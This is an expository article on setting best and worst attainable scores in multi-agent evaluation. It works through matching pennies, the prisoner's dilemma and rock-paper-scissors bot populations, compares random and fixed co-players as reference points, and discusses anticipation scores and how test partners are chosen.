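# Best and worst attainable scores in multi-agent evaluation, with random and fixed co-players as reference points

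## Scores that depend on the other players

Multi-agent evaluation measures how well an agent does in a setting it shares with other agents. The agent may be a computer program, a robot, an animal or a person, and the setting may be a board game, a football match or a negotiation. Testers usually want a score for one participant, the evaluated agent, but that score also depends on the co-players (all the other participants, whether opponents or teammates).

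Even matching pennies, one of the simplest competitive games, shows the problem. Two players simultaneously choose Head or Tail. Player 1 wins if the choices match, and player 2 wins if they differ. A win scores 1 and a loss scores −1. In each cell below, the first number is player 1's score and the second is player 2's.

| | Player 2: Head | Player 2: Tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Head** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
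| **Player 1: Tail** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

The players repeat the game for many steps, and after each step they see what the other one chose. Suppose player 1 always picks Tail. Its average score then depends only on what the opponent picks. It wins every step and averages 1 against an opponent that also always picks Tail, and it averages −1 against one that always picks Head. If the opponent tosses a fair coin, the expected average is 0, and if the opponent picks Tail at random seven times in ten, it is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

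The score of 0.4 means different things against different opponents. Against the opponent that picks Tail seven times in ten, it is the best expected score, which an agent gets by always picking Tail. Against an opponent that always picks Tail, it is a poor result, because the agent lost three steps in ten when it could have scored a perfect 1. Against an opponent that tosses a fair coin, it is luck, since every agent's expected score is 0. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without the highest and lowest values that the game allows. One way to find those limits is to compare play with a random co-player to play with a co-player whose behaviour is fixed.

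### Games, slots and line-ups

The method and most of its vocabulary come from *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests*, a 2014 technical report by Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo. A later copy is dated 2018, but "the 2014 framework" is the better name for the method.

An environment, or game, is the set of rules that turn the players' actions into observations and rewards. It does not include the players. Chess is an environment, while chess against the ten best players in Spain is an environment plus a choice of co-players. This distinction makes it possible to keep the game fixed and vary the co-players.

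Each environment has slots, the positions that agents can occupy, such as player 1 and player 2 in matching pennies or the prey and the three predators in a pursuit game. A team is a set of slots that always receive the same reward. RoboCup Soccer, a football competition for robots, has ten slots in two teams of five, and matching pennies has two teams of one. The rules fix the teams in advance, so players cannot join or leave them as they could an alliance.

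A line-up is the ordered list of agents that fill the slots in one run. The same agent may appear in it twice. If the always-Tail agent fills both slots of matching pennies, it earns 1 as player 1 and −1 as player 2, even though it behaves identically in both. An agent's score therefore depends on its slot as well as on the other agents, so a fair test in this game has to try the evaluated agent in both slots.

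At each step of play, every agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. The reward can depend on what all the agents have done so far. An agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action for every possible history of the agent's own observations, actions and rewards.

The quantity at the centre of everything that follows is the expected average reward, the mean reward per step that an agent can expect with a given line-up. For the agent in slot i of environment μ with line-up l, it is

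Rᵢ(μ, l) = E( lim (rᵢ₁ + rᵢ₂ + … + rᵢₖ) / k ), as the number of steps k grows without end,

where rᵢ₁ is the reward in slot i at step 1, and so on. E stands for the expectation, the average over all the chance events in the game and in the agents' own choices. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo also allow for a discount factor, which gives later steps less weight, but they leave it switched off by default. In games that end after a set number of steps, the average runs over those steps only.

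The average score in a single match can differ greatly from the expected average. Insa Cabrera (2016) checked this in *Towards a Universal Test of Social Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that develops the framework further. The test used Q-learning agents, simple programs that learn from rewards which actions work best. It consisted of 100 line-ups of these agents, with their settings drawn at random, playing matching pennies for ten steps each. The observed averages had a correlation of only 0.18 with the exact expected values, and raising that to 0.7 took 1,866 repetitions of the test. Earlier work on the framework, from 2014, had suggested that a few dozen steps would usually be enough. The limits in this field therefore apply to expected values, and scores from a short run can be far from them.

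### Random and fixed co-players

A random agent picks each of its actions with equal probability and ignores what it observes. It is useful as a reference because no evaluated agent, however clever, can predict its next action better than chance. In matching pennies, the random agent therefore has an expected score of 0 against any opponent, including the strongest one. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo count this against the game as a test of intelligence.

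At the other extreme, a fixed-action agent always takes the same action, such as Head, and anyone who notices can exploit it completely. It is the simplest case of a fixed co-player, one whose policy does not change during the evaluation. A fixed policy can still produce different actions from step to step. An agent that copies its opponent's previous action has a fixed policy, and strictly speaking, so does the random agent.

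A learning agent that starts every run from scratch still follows one policy in the formal sense, since a policy can depend on the whole history of a run. Evaluators should avoid co-players that carry what they learn from one match to the next, because the second agent tested would then face a different opponent from the first, and their scores would no longer be comparable.

### Why rewards need limits

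A score built from rewards can have a highest and lowest value only if the rewards do. If the reward for a single step can be any number, so can the average over steps, and a sum over many games may not converge. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore require every reward to lie between −1 and 1. The expected average reward then lies in the same range, and the framework's anticipation scores are also bounded because they are differences between such averages.

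The choice of −1 and 1 costs nothing. Any rewards with a known minimum and maximum fit into that interval by the formula

new reward = 2 × (old reward − minimum) / (maximum − minimum) − 1,

which keeps the order of the rewards and the proportions between the gaps. Some games need only part of this treatment. In the pursuit game of the 2014 framework, three predators try to catch a prey. An episode lasts six steps, the first five pay nothing and the last pays 6 or −6. Those numbers are outside the interval, but the average over the episode is always 1 or −1.

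A score that combines several games gives a weight to each game, slot and line-up, and these weights must also add up to a finite total. Setting the total to 1 is convenient because the combined score is then a weighted average.

Pac-Man, the arcade game in which the player eats pills in a maze while ghosts chase it, does not meet the basic requirement because its score has no upper limit. The player keeps collecting points for as long as it keeps clearing levels. One could divide the points by the time played, but Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo object that this would significantly change the aim of the game. That seems right, since a player trying to score quickly would play differently from one trying to survive for a long time.

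### The prisoner's dilemma on the same scale

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates the rescaling. The police ask each of two suspects whether the other is guilty. Each can cooperate with the other by keeping quiet, or blame the other. If both cooperate, each spends 2 units of time in prison. If both blame, each spends 3. If only one blames, the blamer serves 1 and the other serves 4. Less prison is better, so the rewards are −1, −2, −3 and −4, which the formula rescales to 1, 1/3, −1/3 and −1.

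| | Player 2: cooperate | Player 2: blame |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: cooperate** | 1/3, 1/3 | −1, 1 |
| **Player 1: blame** | 1, −1 | −1/3, −1/3 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, as in matching pennies, the players repeat the game, each sees the other's last action, and each forms a team of one. In matching pennies, the two rewards in every cell add up to 0, so one player's gain is always the other's loss. In the prisoner's dilemma, they add up to 2/3 when both players cooperate and −2/3 when both blame, so the players can do well or badly together. The prisoner's dilemma is also symmetric, so a strategy earns the same in either slot and a tester needs to try only one.

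How good the score of 0.4 is depends on the co-player. If the co-player always cooperates, an agent scores lowest by always cooperating too, which gives 1/3, and highest by always blaming, which gives 1. A score of 0.4 is close to the bottom of that range, and an agent gets it by blaming on one step in ten. If the co-player always blames, the range runs from −1 to −1/3, so no agent can reach 0.4. Both ranges cover only part of the interval from −1 to 1. Bounded rewards guarantee that limits exist, but the limits have to be worked out separately for each game.

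### Where the framework comes from

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo wanted to know which games could test social intelligence, rather than how to calibrate scores. Psychologists have mostly measured social intelligence through traits and tasks they associate with it, such as matching an emotion to a face or putting a story in order. The 2014 framework instead starts by defining an agent's social intelligence as its expected performance over a set of environments, slots and line-ups, each with its own weight.

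Disappointing results from an earlier test motivated this. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as performance across a very wide range of environments, and researchers later built a prototype test inspired by that definition. Insa Cabrera reports that humans tended to score about the same on it as fairly simple programs. One possible explanation is that randomly generated environments almost never contain anything that behaves like another agent, so the test did not measure the social part of intelligence at all.

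The definition of social intelligence leaves the choice of other agents open, and what it measures depends on which ones are chosen. Doing well among worms or sea sponges, to use the thesis's examples, is not what people usually mean by social intelligence. To compare games, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo therefore considered all possible choices of agents. For each of several properties, including how much an agent's rewards depend on the other agents and how much it gains from anticipating them, they considered the lowest and highest values possible in a given game. They call this range General, though "attainable range" is more descriptive.

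They did this for five games: matching pennies, the prisoner's dilemma, the pursuit game, Pac-Man and RoboCup Soccer. They proved most of the values for the first three, but Pac-Man and RoboCup Soccer were too complex for proofs, so the ranges for those two are informal estimates. They were looking for a test of social intelligence and judged none of the five games valid. Matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma are too narrow. In the pursuit game and Pac-Man, well-coordinated pursuers win whatever the prey does, and RoboCup Soccer also requires other skills, such as predicting where a ball will go. The ranges are still useful because they follow from the payoff rules and the formulas for the properties, so a reader can accept them without accepting the definition of social intelligence.

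*Instrumental Properties of Social Testbeds* (Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo, 2015) changed the formulas. It tightened the 2014 definition of a team, under which two slots are in the same team if they receive the same reward at every step. Read literally, that definition could include two prisoners who happen to cooperate all the time and earn 1/3 each. The 2015 version adds that the rewards must be equal whichever agents are present. It also uses an "expected result", of which the average reward is only one possible form. The anticipation scores do not appear in the 2015 paper.

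Insa Cabrera's thesis keeps both changes, sets a team's reward to the mean of its members' individual rewards, and revises the anticipation scores. It averages an agent's score over the co-players in the test population, whereas the 2014 version used only the co-player that suited the agent best. The cooperative score now counts only the evaluated agent's rewards, with a factor of one half, instead of both teammates' rewards, with a factor of one quarter.

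These revisions did not change the limits for matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma. In the pursuit game, the upper limit of the competitive score rose from 1/2 to 1, while the lower limit stayed at −1. Something in the calculation besides the switch to averages must have changed, because an average is never larger than the maximum it replaces. One possibility is the assumption, stated in the thesis, that every agent knows which slot it starts in.

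## Two scores measured against a random co-player

The 2014 framework has two scores for how much an agent gains from anticipating the other players: competitive anticipation (AComp) for opponents and cooperative anticipation (ACoop) for teammates. Each compares the rewards an agent gets when a particular co-player is present to those it gets when a random agent takes that co-player's place. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo call anticipation a "very elusive" concept to formalise and offer the two formulas as an approximation.

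### Competitive anticipation

Put agent a in slot i and agent b in slot j, where the two slots belong to different teams. Then

AComp(a, b) = ½ × [ Rᵢ(a, b) − Rᵢ(a, random) ]

Rᵢ(a, b) is a's expected average reward against b, and Rᵢ(a, random) is the same quantity with a random agent in b's slot. The score uses only a's rewards. If the game has more slots, the same agents fill them in both terms, and the score is a weighted average over the possible ways of filling them.

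Each reward lies between −1 and 1, so the difference between two rewards lies between −2 and 2, and the factor ½ scales the score to a nominal range of −1 to 1. To score 1, an agent must get the highest possible reward against b and the lowest possible reward against the random agent. This is impossible in many games, so the attainable range is often narrower.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that always blames earns 1 against an agent that always cooperates. A random opponent cooperates half the time, so against it the always-Blame agent earns 1 on half the steps and −1/3 on the other half, an average of 1/3. Its score is

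AComp = ½ × (1 − 1/3) = 1/3.

If the opponent always blames too, the agent earns only −1/3, and AComp is ½ × (−1/3 − 1/3) = −1/3.

A positive score means that the agent earns more against this opponent than against a random one, a negative score means that it earns less, and zero means that it earns the same. The score doesn't measure how well the agent plays. The always-Blame agent gets −1/3 against another always-Blame agent even though blaming is the best response there. Similarly, a strong chess program beats a random mover practically every time, so its reference reward is close to 1 and its AComp can hardly rise above 0 against anyone. If it draws every game with an equally strong program, and a draw counts as 0, its AComp is about −½.

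### Cooperative anticipation

For two slots in the same team, the formula takes in both agents' rewards:

ACoop(a, b) = ¼ × [ Rᵢ(a, b) + Rⱼ(a, b) − Rᵢ(a, random) − Rⱼ(random, b) ]

The first two terms are what a and b earn when they play together. The formula subtracts what a earns with a random agent in b's slot and what b earns with a random agent in a's slot. With four rewards, the total lies between −4 and 4, so a quarter of it lies between −1 and 1. Since teammates always receive the same reward, ACoop is half the difference between the pair's reward and the average of the two rewards with a random partner.

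In a simple game, two teammates each choose A or B. Both get 1 if their choices match and −1 if they don't. With a random partner, any agent matches half the time and earns 0 on average.

| Pair | Reward together | Reward with a random partner | ACoop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-A and always-A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Always-A and always-B | −1 | 0 | −½ |
| Copier and always-A | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Copier and always-B | 1 | 0 | ½ |

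The copier repeats its partner's previous action. If the partner never changes its action, the copier matches it on every step after the first, and a mismatch on the first step does not affect the long-run average.

### From one pair to a whole test

A test usually has a set of evaluated agents and a set of co-players. For each evaluated agent and each pair of slots, the 2014 version takes the highest score the agent reaches with any co-player in the set. It then averages these scores over the evaluated agents and the pairs of slots, using weights the tester chooses. The result describes the whole test, meaning the game and its players, more than it describes any one agent.

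Averaging over slots matters in asymmetric games. Suppose the always-Tail agent in matching pennies can only face another always-Tail agent. Its AComp is ½ as player 1 and −½ as player 2, so its average over the two slots is 0. If the tester adds an always-Head opponent, the agent has an opponent it can beat in each slot, and its score rises to ½. Because the formula takes a maximum, adding co-players to a two-player test can raise a score but never lower it.

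The maximum also does not distinguish a rigid agent from an adaptable one. Suppose the co-players in the matching game are always-A and always-B. An always-A agent scores ½ with one of them and −½ with the other, while the copier scores ½ with both. Under the 2014 rule, both agents get ½. Under the revision by Insa Cabrera, which averages over the co-players, the always-A agent gets 0 and the copier keeps its ½. The average is better for comparing agents, but the maximum is useful for finding out whether a test contains at least one co-player that an agent can benefit from.

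### Why the reference is a random agent

A random agent is available in every game with a finite list of actions. Nobody has to train it or make design decisions about it, and two testers working independently will use the same one. A trained reference agent would depend on the training method, the training budget and chance.

The main reason, though, is that nobody can predict a random agent's next action better than chance. Insa Cabrera argues that anticipation is therefore useless against such an opponent, so any reward the evaluated agent earns must come from its other abilities. Subtracting that reward is meant to leave the part due to anticipation.

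The reference reward need not be 0; for the always-Blame agent, it is 1/3. That agent does well against a random opponent because blaming earns a higher reward than cooperating whatever the opponent does, so choosing to blame requires no forecast. Insa Cabrera suggests that including some indicator of the reference would make the scores easier to interpret. This seems worth doing, because the same AComp can come from very different rewards. An AComp of 1/3 could come from rewards of 1 against the opponent and 1/3 against the random agent, or from 1/3 and −1/3.

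Researchers who model human play have also long used a random player as a starting point. In their models, people reason a few steps ahead from a "level-0" player, who does not think strategically about the others and, in most of these models, picks actions uniformly at random. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Models of Level-0 Behavior for Predicting Human Behavior in Games*, grant that this assumption works for any game because it requires no insight into the game's structure, but they object that it is often implausible, for example when one action always gives every player a very low payoff. Using data from ten experimental studies, they replaced uniform play with simple rules, such as favouring the action with the best worst-case payoff, and their predictions became much more accurate.

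Implausibility matters less in a reference agent than in a prediction, because a reference agent does not have to resemble anybody. But the bad action in Wright and Leyton-Brown's example is a problem here too. Suppose the matching game gets a third action, C, and both players receive −1 whenever either of them picks it. No sensible agent would choose C, but the random agent chooses it a third of the time. An always-A agent now earns −1/3 with a random partner instead of 0. The ACoop of two always-A agents therefore rises from ½ to 2/3, although they play exactly as before. The scores depend on which actions the game's designer listed, including actions that no sensible agent would choose.

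### Larger teams, and games without teammates

ACoop measures two teammates at a time, which can give misleading results in teams of three or more. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo point out that coordination sometimes works only if the whole team takes part, and that one random member can be very disruptive. Suppose three agents each choose A or B, and the team gets 1 if all three choices match and −1 otherwise. Three always-A agents earn 1. If a random agent replaces one of them, the average drops to 0, even though the other two still coordinate perfectly. If the third member instead always picks B, two always-A agents earn −1. Replacing one of them with a random agent still gives −1, because the remaining always-A agent never matches the third member, so the perfectly coordinated pair gets an ACoop of 0.

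The proposed remedy extends the definition from two agents to the whole team. One natural version would compare the full team's reward with what each member earns when all its teammates are random. In the three-player game, the full team earns 1, and an always-A agent with two random partners earns −½, because both partners pick A only a quarter of the time. This comparison would cover the whole team, but the reference score would fall further as teams grew.

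ACoop is undefined in some games. The formula averages over pairs of slots in the same team, and if every team has one slot, there are no such pairs. The 2014 version also includes pairs from different teams when there are at least three teams, since two players may join forces against a third. Insa Cabrera leaves these alliances out and suggests that a separate score might suit them better. In games with two teams of one slot each, such as matching pennies and the prisoner's dilemma, neither kind of pair exists, so the average would require dividing by zero.

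This is odd for the prisoner's dilemma, where one of the two actions is called "cooperate". Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo reply that this action improves the other player's reward and not the agent's own. They add that one could treat the two prisoners as a single team whose reward is the mean of their rewards. The team then gets 1/3 if both cooperate, 0 if only one blames and −1/3 if both blame. An always-Cooperate agent with a random partner earns 1/6, so two such agents have an ACoop of ½ × (1/3 − 1/6) = 1/12. Two always-Blame agents have an ACoop of −1/12.

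ACoop now has a value, but there is no longer a dilemma. Cooperating adds 1/3 to the shared reward whatever the partner does, so neither player has any reason to guess what the other will choose. A pair can still get a positive score for cooperative anticipation.

### Does a high score show foresight?

In their summary of the scores, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo interpret an AComp of 1 as perfect anticipation of opponents and −1 as complete failure. The prisoner's dilemma can be used to check this interpretation. Against an opponent that always cooperates, an always-Blame agent, an always-Cooperate agent and a random agent all have an AComp of 1/3. The always-Cooperate agent, for example, earns 1/3 against that opponent and −1/3 against a random one. None of the three agents takes the opponent into account, and only always-Blame is a best response.

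The payoffs explain the coincidence. Blaming adds 2/3 to a player's own reward and takes 4/3 from the other player's, whatever the other player does. AComp in this game therefore splits exactly into two parts:

AComp = ⅓ × (agent's blame rate against the opponent − its blame rate against the random agent) + ⅔ × (½ − opponent's blame rate),

where a blame rate is the share of steps on which a player blames. The part with the factor ⅔ depends only on how much more often the opponent cooperates than a random agent would. For an agent that plays the same way against everyone, the rest is zero, and its whole score comes from the opponent's behaviour.

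The part with the factor ⅓ does depend on how the agent adapts, but it can be positive because the agent plays poorly against the random agent. For example, an agent might blame until its opponent blames, then always cooperate. Against an opponent that always cooperates, it blames forever and earns 1. Against a random agent, it soon switches to cooperating and earns −1/3. Its AComp is 2/3, the highest the game allows and twice that of the always-Blame agent. The extra 1/3 comes entirely from poor play against the random agent, since the always-Blame agent does just as well against the cooperator and better against the random agent.

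The score is more informative when opponents react. Tit-for-tat cooperates on the first step and then copies the other player's previous action. Against it, the always-Cooperate agent has an AComp of 1/3 and the always-Blame agent has −1/3, because each agent's behaviour determines how the opponent treats it. However, the always-Cooperate agent has not foreseen anything, since it takes the same action every time and that action happens to suit this opponent.

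AComp and ACoop measure the benefit of having a particular co-player instead of a random one, and foresight is only one possible source of that benefit. Testing an agent with several co-players that require different actions, such as the always-A and always-B partners in the matching game, gives better evidence of foresight.

In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026) had large language models play 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 bots and compared the results with existing data from 411 people who had faced the same bots. A win was worth 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against a random opponent, every player would average 2/3 of a point per round, so subtracting a random reference would lower everyone's score equally and leave the comparison between people and models unchanged.

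One kind of bot usually plays the move that beats the player's previous move. A player could win about nine rounds in ten against it by cycling through rock, scissors and paper without looking at the bot's moves. Other bots look for patterns in the player's moves and counter the move they predict, so a bot that detected the cycle would beat that player every time. A high win rate against one bot could therefore be luck, but it is hard to win often against many different bots without adapting to each.

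The strongest language models won more often than people did. Wang and colleagues thought win rates alone could not explain why, so they used AlphaEvolve, a system that writes and improves computer programs, to find short programs that predict a player's next move. The best simple programs for people and for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both track the opponent's behaviour, but the one for Gemini does so in a more sophisticated way. This is more direct evidence of anticipation than a difference between two average rewards, although Wang and colleagues caution that a program can predict a player's choices without working the way the player does.

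## How the choice of co-players changes the range

The attainable range covers every possible choice of agents, but a real test has one particular set of co-players, which usually makes part of that range unattainable. In the prisoner's dilemma, AComp can lie anywhere from −2/3 to 2/3, because an agent's average reward can be anything from −1 to 1 depending on the opponent, but only −1/3 to 1/3 against a random one. If the only opponent always cooperates, AComp can only lie between 0 and 2/3, and if the only opponent always blames, between −2/3 and 0. An AComp of 0 is therefore the worst possible score against the opponent that always cooperates and the best possible score against the one that always blames.

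When the only opponent is a random agent, the range narrows further. The two rewards that AComp compares are then the same, so every agent gets 0.

### The lowest maximum and the highest minimum

Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo describe the effect of co-players with two more ranges, called Left and Right. For both, they imagine one person picking the co-players and then another, who knows that choice, picking the evaluated agents. For Left, the first person wants the value of some property to be low and the second wants it to be high. For Right, their aims are reversed.

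Left maximum = min over co-players of ( max over evaluated agents of the property )

Right minimum = max over co-players of ( min over evaluated agents of the property )

Left runs from the bottom of the attainable range to the Left maximum, and Right runs from the Right minimum to the top. Suppose a tester has only two possible sets of co-players. With one set the property can lie between 0 and 0.3, and with the other between 0.6 and 1. Left is then 0 to 0.3, because the worst choice of co-players keeps the property at or below 0.3 whoever takes the test. Right is 0.6 to 1, because the best choice guarantees at least 0.6.

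Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo define Left and Right only for properties that run from 0 to 1, where a higher value means a better test. They view AComp and ACoop, which run from −1 to 1, as describing the kind of social ability a game requires, so neither end of the range is better. Left and Right could still be calculated the same way for AComp, and the prisoner's dilemma example suggests that the result would be useful.

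### Reward dependency and fine discrimination

Two of the 0-to-1 properties directly concern scores. The first, reward dependency, measures whether an agent's rewards change with its co-players. Each comparison keeps the agent and its slot the same but uses two different line-ups of co-players, and gives 1 if the agent's expected average rewards differ and 0 if they are equal. Reward dependency is the average of these values over all pairs of line-ups, evaluated agents and slots.

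Fine discrimination measures whether different agents get different rewards when their co-players stay the same. Each comparison again gives 1 or 0, and the measure is the average over pairs of evaluated agents.

The calculations in the 2014 report all use 1 for different and 0 for equal, but several captions mistakenly state the reverse.

In all three games below, the attainable range of both properties is 0 to 1, although the upper end is a conjecture for reward dependency in the pursuit game. Left and Right are as follows.

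| | Reward dependency: Left | Reward dependency: Right | Fine discrimination: Left | Fine discrimination: Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Pursuit game | 0 | 13/28 to 1 | 0 | 0 to 1 |

A tester can easily force reward dependency down to 0 in any game by picking two co-players that behave identically, such as two always-Head agents. No evaluated agent can tell them apart, so each earns the same reward with both.

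In the prisoner's dilemma, using one co-player that always cooperates and another that always blames guarantees a reward dependency of 1. Any agent earns at least 1/3 with the first and at most −1/3 with the second, so its two rewards differ by at least 2/3. This is far more than the yes-or-no comparison requires, since it would count even a difference of 0.001. In matching pennies, no choice of co-players guarantees a reward dependency above 0, because a random agent earns 0 against every co-player.

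For the pursuit game, Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo give an approximate Right minimum of 13/28. Two co-players can fill the three remaining slots in eight ways, which makes 28 pairs of line-ups. On average, at least 13 of these pairs give the evaluated agent different results. This is close to the maximum of 16 that is possible when nobody plays at random. Every episode then ends in a win or a loss, so the most pairs differ when four line-ups lead to a win and four to a loss.

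Bad co-players can also remove all fine discrimination. In matching pennies a single random opponent is enough, since every agent gets 0 against it. The prisoner's dilemma requires a more elaborate co-player that keeps a running total of the evaluated agent's rewards. When the total is above 0, this co-player blames, and the agent gets −1/3 or −1. Otherwise it cooperates, and the agent gets 1/3 or 1. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo list this result as a conjecture, but it has a short proof. Each step changes the total by at most 1, raising it when it is 0 or below and lowering it when it is above 0, so the total stays between −1 and 1. After k steps the average is therefore within 1/k of 0 whatever the agent does, even though the co-player responds to the agent's rewards.

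The Right range for fine discrimination is not very informative. Its minimum is 0 in all three games because the evaluated agents may be two copies of the same agent, and copies get the same expected reward with any co-players.

Left and Right also treat each property separately. The co-players that are best for one property may be poor for another, so a tester may be unable to reach several of these bounds at once. Insa-Cabrera and Hernández-Orallo expect that a real test, with one set of co-players, will give ranges that hardly resemble Left or Right. The tester needs the lowest and highest scores possible with that set. In matching pennies with an always-Head and an always-Tail opponent, an agent's average score can be anything from −1 to 1. If the tester adds a random opponent and gives all three equal weight, the range shrinks to between −2/3 and 2/3, because a third of the test always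 yields 0.

### What random and fixed-action opponents fail to reveal

The random opponent is less extreme in other games, but scores against it still give no information about how an agent responds to others. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent that blames on a share p of the steps earns −1/3 + 2p/3 against it. Tit-for-tat copies the random sequence, so it blames half the time and earns 0. A second random agent also earns 0, as does an agent that alternates between the two actions regardless of what its opponent does.

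A fixed-action opponent has nearly the opposite weakness. It allows the full range of scores in matching pennies, but a very simple rule earns the highest score. The table gives the long-run average rewards of three agents playing as player 1, who wins when the choices match. The first always plays Head. The second repeats its action after a win and switches after a loss. The third remembers what the opponent played after each action the last time, and expects the opponent to do the same again.

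| Player 1 | Against always-Head | Against always-Tail | Against an alternating opponent | Against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Head | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Switch after a loss | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remember what came next | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All three agents score perfectly when the always-Head opponent is the only one. Adding the always-Tail opponent reveals a weakness in the first agent but not in the second. The second agent loses every step after the first against an opponent that alternates between Head and Tail. Against an opponent that repeats the cycle Head, Head, Tail, Tail, the third agent's predictions are soon always wrong. Each new opponent can reveal a weakness that the earlier ones did not, so a perfect score shows only that the agent can deal with the opponents it met.

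### An early experiment with a random agent

In games with more players, a random agent can also interfere with the other players. *On the influence of intelligence in (social) intelligence testing environments* (Insa-Cabrera, Benacloch-Ayuso and Hernández-Orallo, 2018) reports a 2012 experiment in which this may have happened.

The agents moved among nine connected cells. Two figures, Good and Evil, followed a repeating route and left positive and negative rewards. A reward halved at every step until it was picked up, and agents in the same cell shared it. The experimenters used 100 randomly generated environments and six agents: an oracle that was given Good's next location, a simple follower that moved towards Good when it was in a neighbouring cell, a random agent, and three learning programs (Q-learning, SARSA and QV-learning).

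When each agent was alone in the space, the follower averaged slightly above 0.5, the random agent averaged 0, and the learners slowly approached the follower's score over 10,000 steps. When all six agents competed, the learners did no better than the random agent. The oracle and the follower might have been taking all the rewards, so the experimenters removed them. The three learners, left with the random agent, still had not reached 0.02 after 10,000 steps. When the experimenters removed the random agent too, Q-learning and SARSA came close to 0.2, and QV-learning reached about 0.1.

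Insa-Cabrera and colleagues blame the size of the learners' tables, which stored a separate estimate for every arrangement of agents and rewards the learners might see. Each additional agent multiplied the number of arrangements, and a random agent did so without adding any pattern to learn. But the last run was also ten times as long as the others, at 100,000 steps, so the improvement may have come from the extra practice. Running the group with the random agent for 100,000 steps would have separated the two explanations.

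The experiment is now mainly of historical interest, since learners based on neural networks can generalise between similar situations and do not need a table entry for each one. But it still matters for anyone who uses a random agent as a reference, because it shows that the agent's score in a game with several players depends on who the other players are. The environments were designed so that a random agent alone would average 0. With five competitors present, its average fell slightly below 0, because they took most of the positive rewards and left the negative ones.

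### Testing against a population of bots

A larger and more varied set of opponents avoids some of these problems. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) uses 43 bots, most of them entries to programming competitions from around 2000. Some are trivial, such as one that always plays rock and one that takes its moves from the digits of pi. Others keep several models of the opponent and use whichever has worked best so far. A match lasts 1,000 rounds, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, so dividing a total by 1,000 puts it on the scale from −1 to 1.

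Each agent gets two scores. Population return is its average total against a bot drawn at random from the 43 bots. Within-population exploitability is the average total that the most successful of the 43 wins from it, so lower is better.

| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Always rock | −610 | 1,000 |
| Uniformly random | 0 | 9 |
| Greenberg, the best bot | 288 | 4 |

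The random agent's true exploitability is 0. The measured value of 9 comes from taking the highest of many noisy averages. Exploitability alone would make the random agent look about as good as Greenberg, but population return shows that it never exploits its opponents. This requires weak bots in the population, because if all the opponents played uniformly at random, every population return would be 0, as in matching pennies.

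Greenberg scored 288 out of 1,000, but 1,000 is unattainable because one of the 43 bots is itself random and several others are hard to beat. Lanctot and colleagues also trained learning programs against each bot separately, and the best of these averaged 420 points per match. An agent that knew which bot it was facing could therefore average about 420 by playing like the program trained against that bot. Greenberg scores roughly two thirds of that, and it has to work out who its opponent is during the match.

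One drawback of a known population is that agents can train on it. IMPALA, a learning program, reached a population return of 220 after training against all the bots. When Lanctot and colleagues instead trained it on 33 bots and tested it on the other 10, it averaged only 120 to 130 across 50 different splits. Nearly half of the original score apparently came from familiarity with the opponents. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test scenarios, also tests agents with co-players they have not trained with.

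As Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge, the exploitability score can reveal a weakness only if one of the 43 bots happens to exploit it. On average, the bots won about 75% as much from each other as the specially trained programs did. The method also needs a set of hand-written bots, which few games have.

### Choosing test partners by their best responses

In games without such a stock, testers have to make their own co-players, and recent work on cooperation focuses on how to choose them. Much of this work is on ad hoc teamwork, in which an agent has to cooperate with teammates it has never met. A common idea is that using two test partners is worthwhile only if they have different best responses. In the matching game from earlier, where two teammates each choose A or B, adding a second always-A partner to the test makes no difference, but adding an always-B partner means that an agent has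 to adapt to do well with both.

ZSC-Eval is a 2024 evaluation method for choosing partners whose best responses behave as differently as possible. The tester trains a best response to each candidate partner and counts how often various events happen while the two play. The counts form a vector for each candidate. To measure how much the directions of a set of vectors differ, the tester computes the determinant of the matrix of similarities between them. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which is 0 if the two best responses behave identically and 1 if they have nothing in common.

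*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) uses this procedure to pick 12 test partners for each kitchen layout, from 60 candidates in a version of the cooking game Overcooked and from 24 in a similar game about burritos. *CooT* (2025) also follows ZSC-Eval but adds copies of the chosen partners from earlier in training, so that the set includes less skilled players. This seems sensible because a determinant of best responses does not directly measure whether a set covers different skill levels.

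*ROTATE* (2025) compares rewards instead of events. It pairs each test teammate with its own best response and with the best responses to all the other teammates. If a teammate does about as well with the others' best responses as with its own, it requires no special adaptation, so *ROTATE* drops it from the test.

Some of the teammates in *ROTATE* come from BRDiv, a training method designed to produce this kind of difference. BRDiv trains teammates to earn high rewards with their own partners and low rewards with the best responses to other teammates, as *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) explains. The risk is that teammates achieve the second aim by sabotaging any agent they do not recognise. *ROTATE* does report more adversarial behaviour from BRDiv teammates than from its other test teammates.

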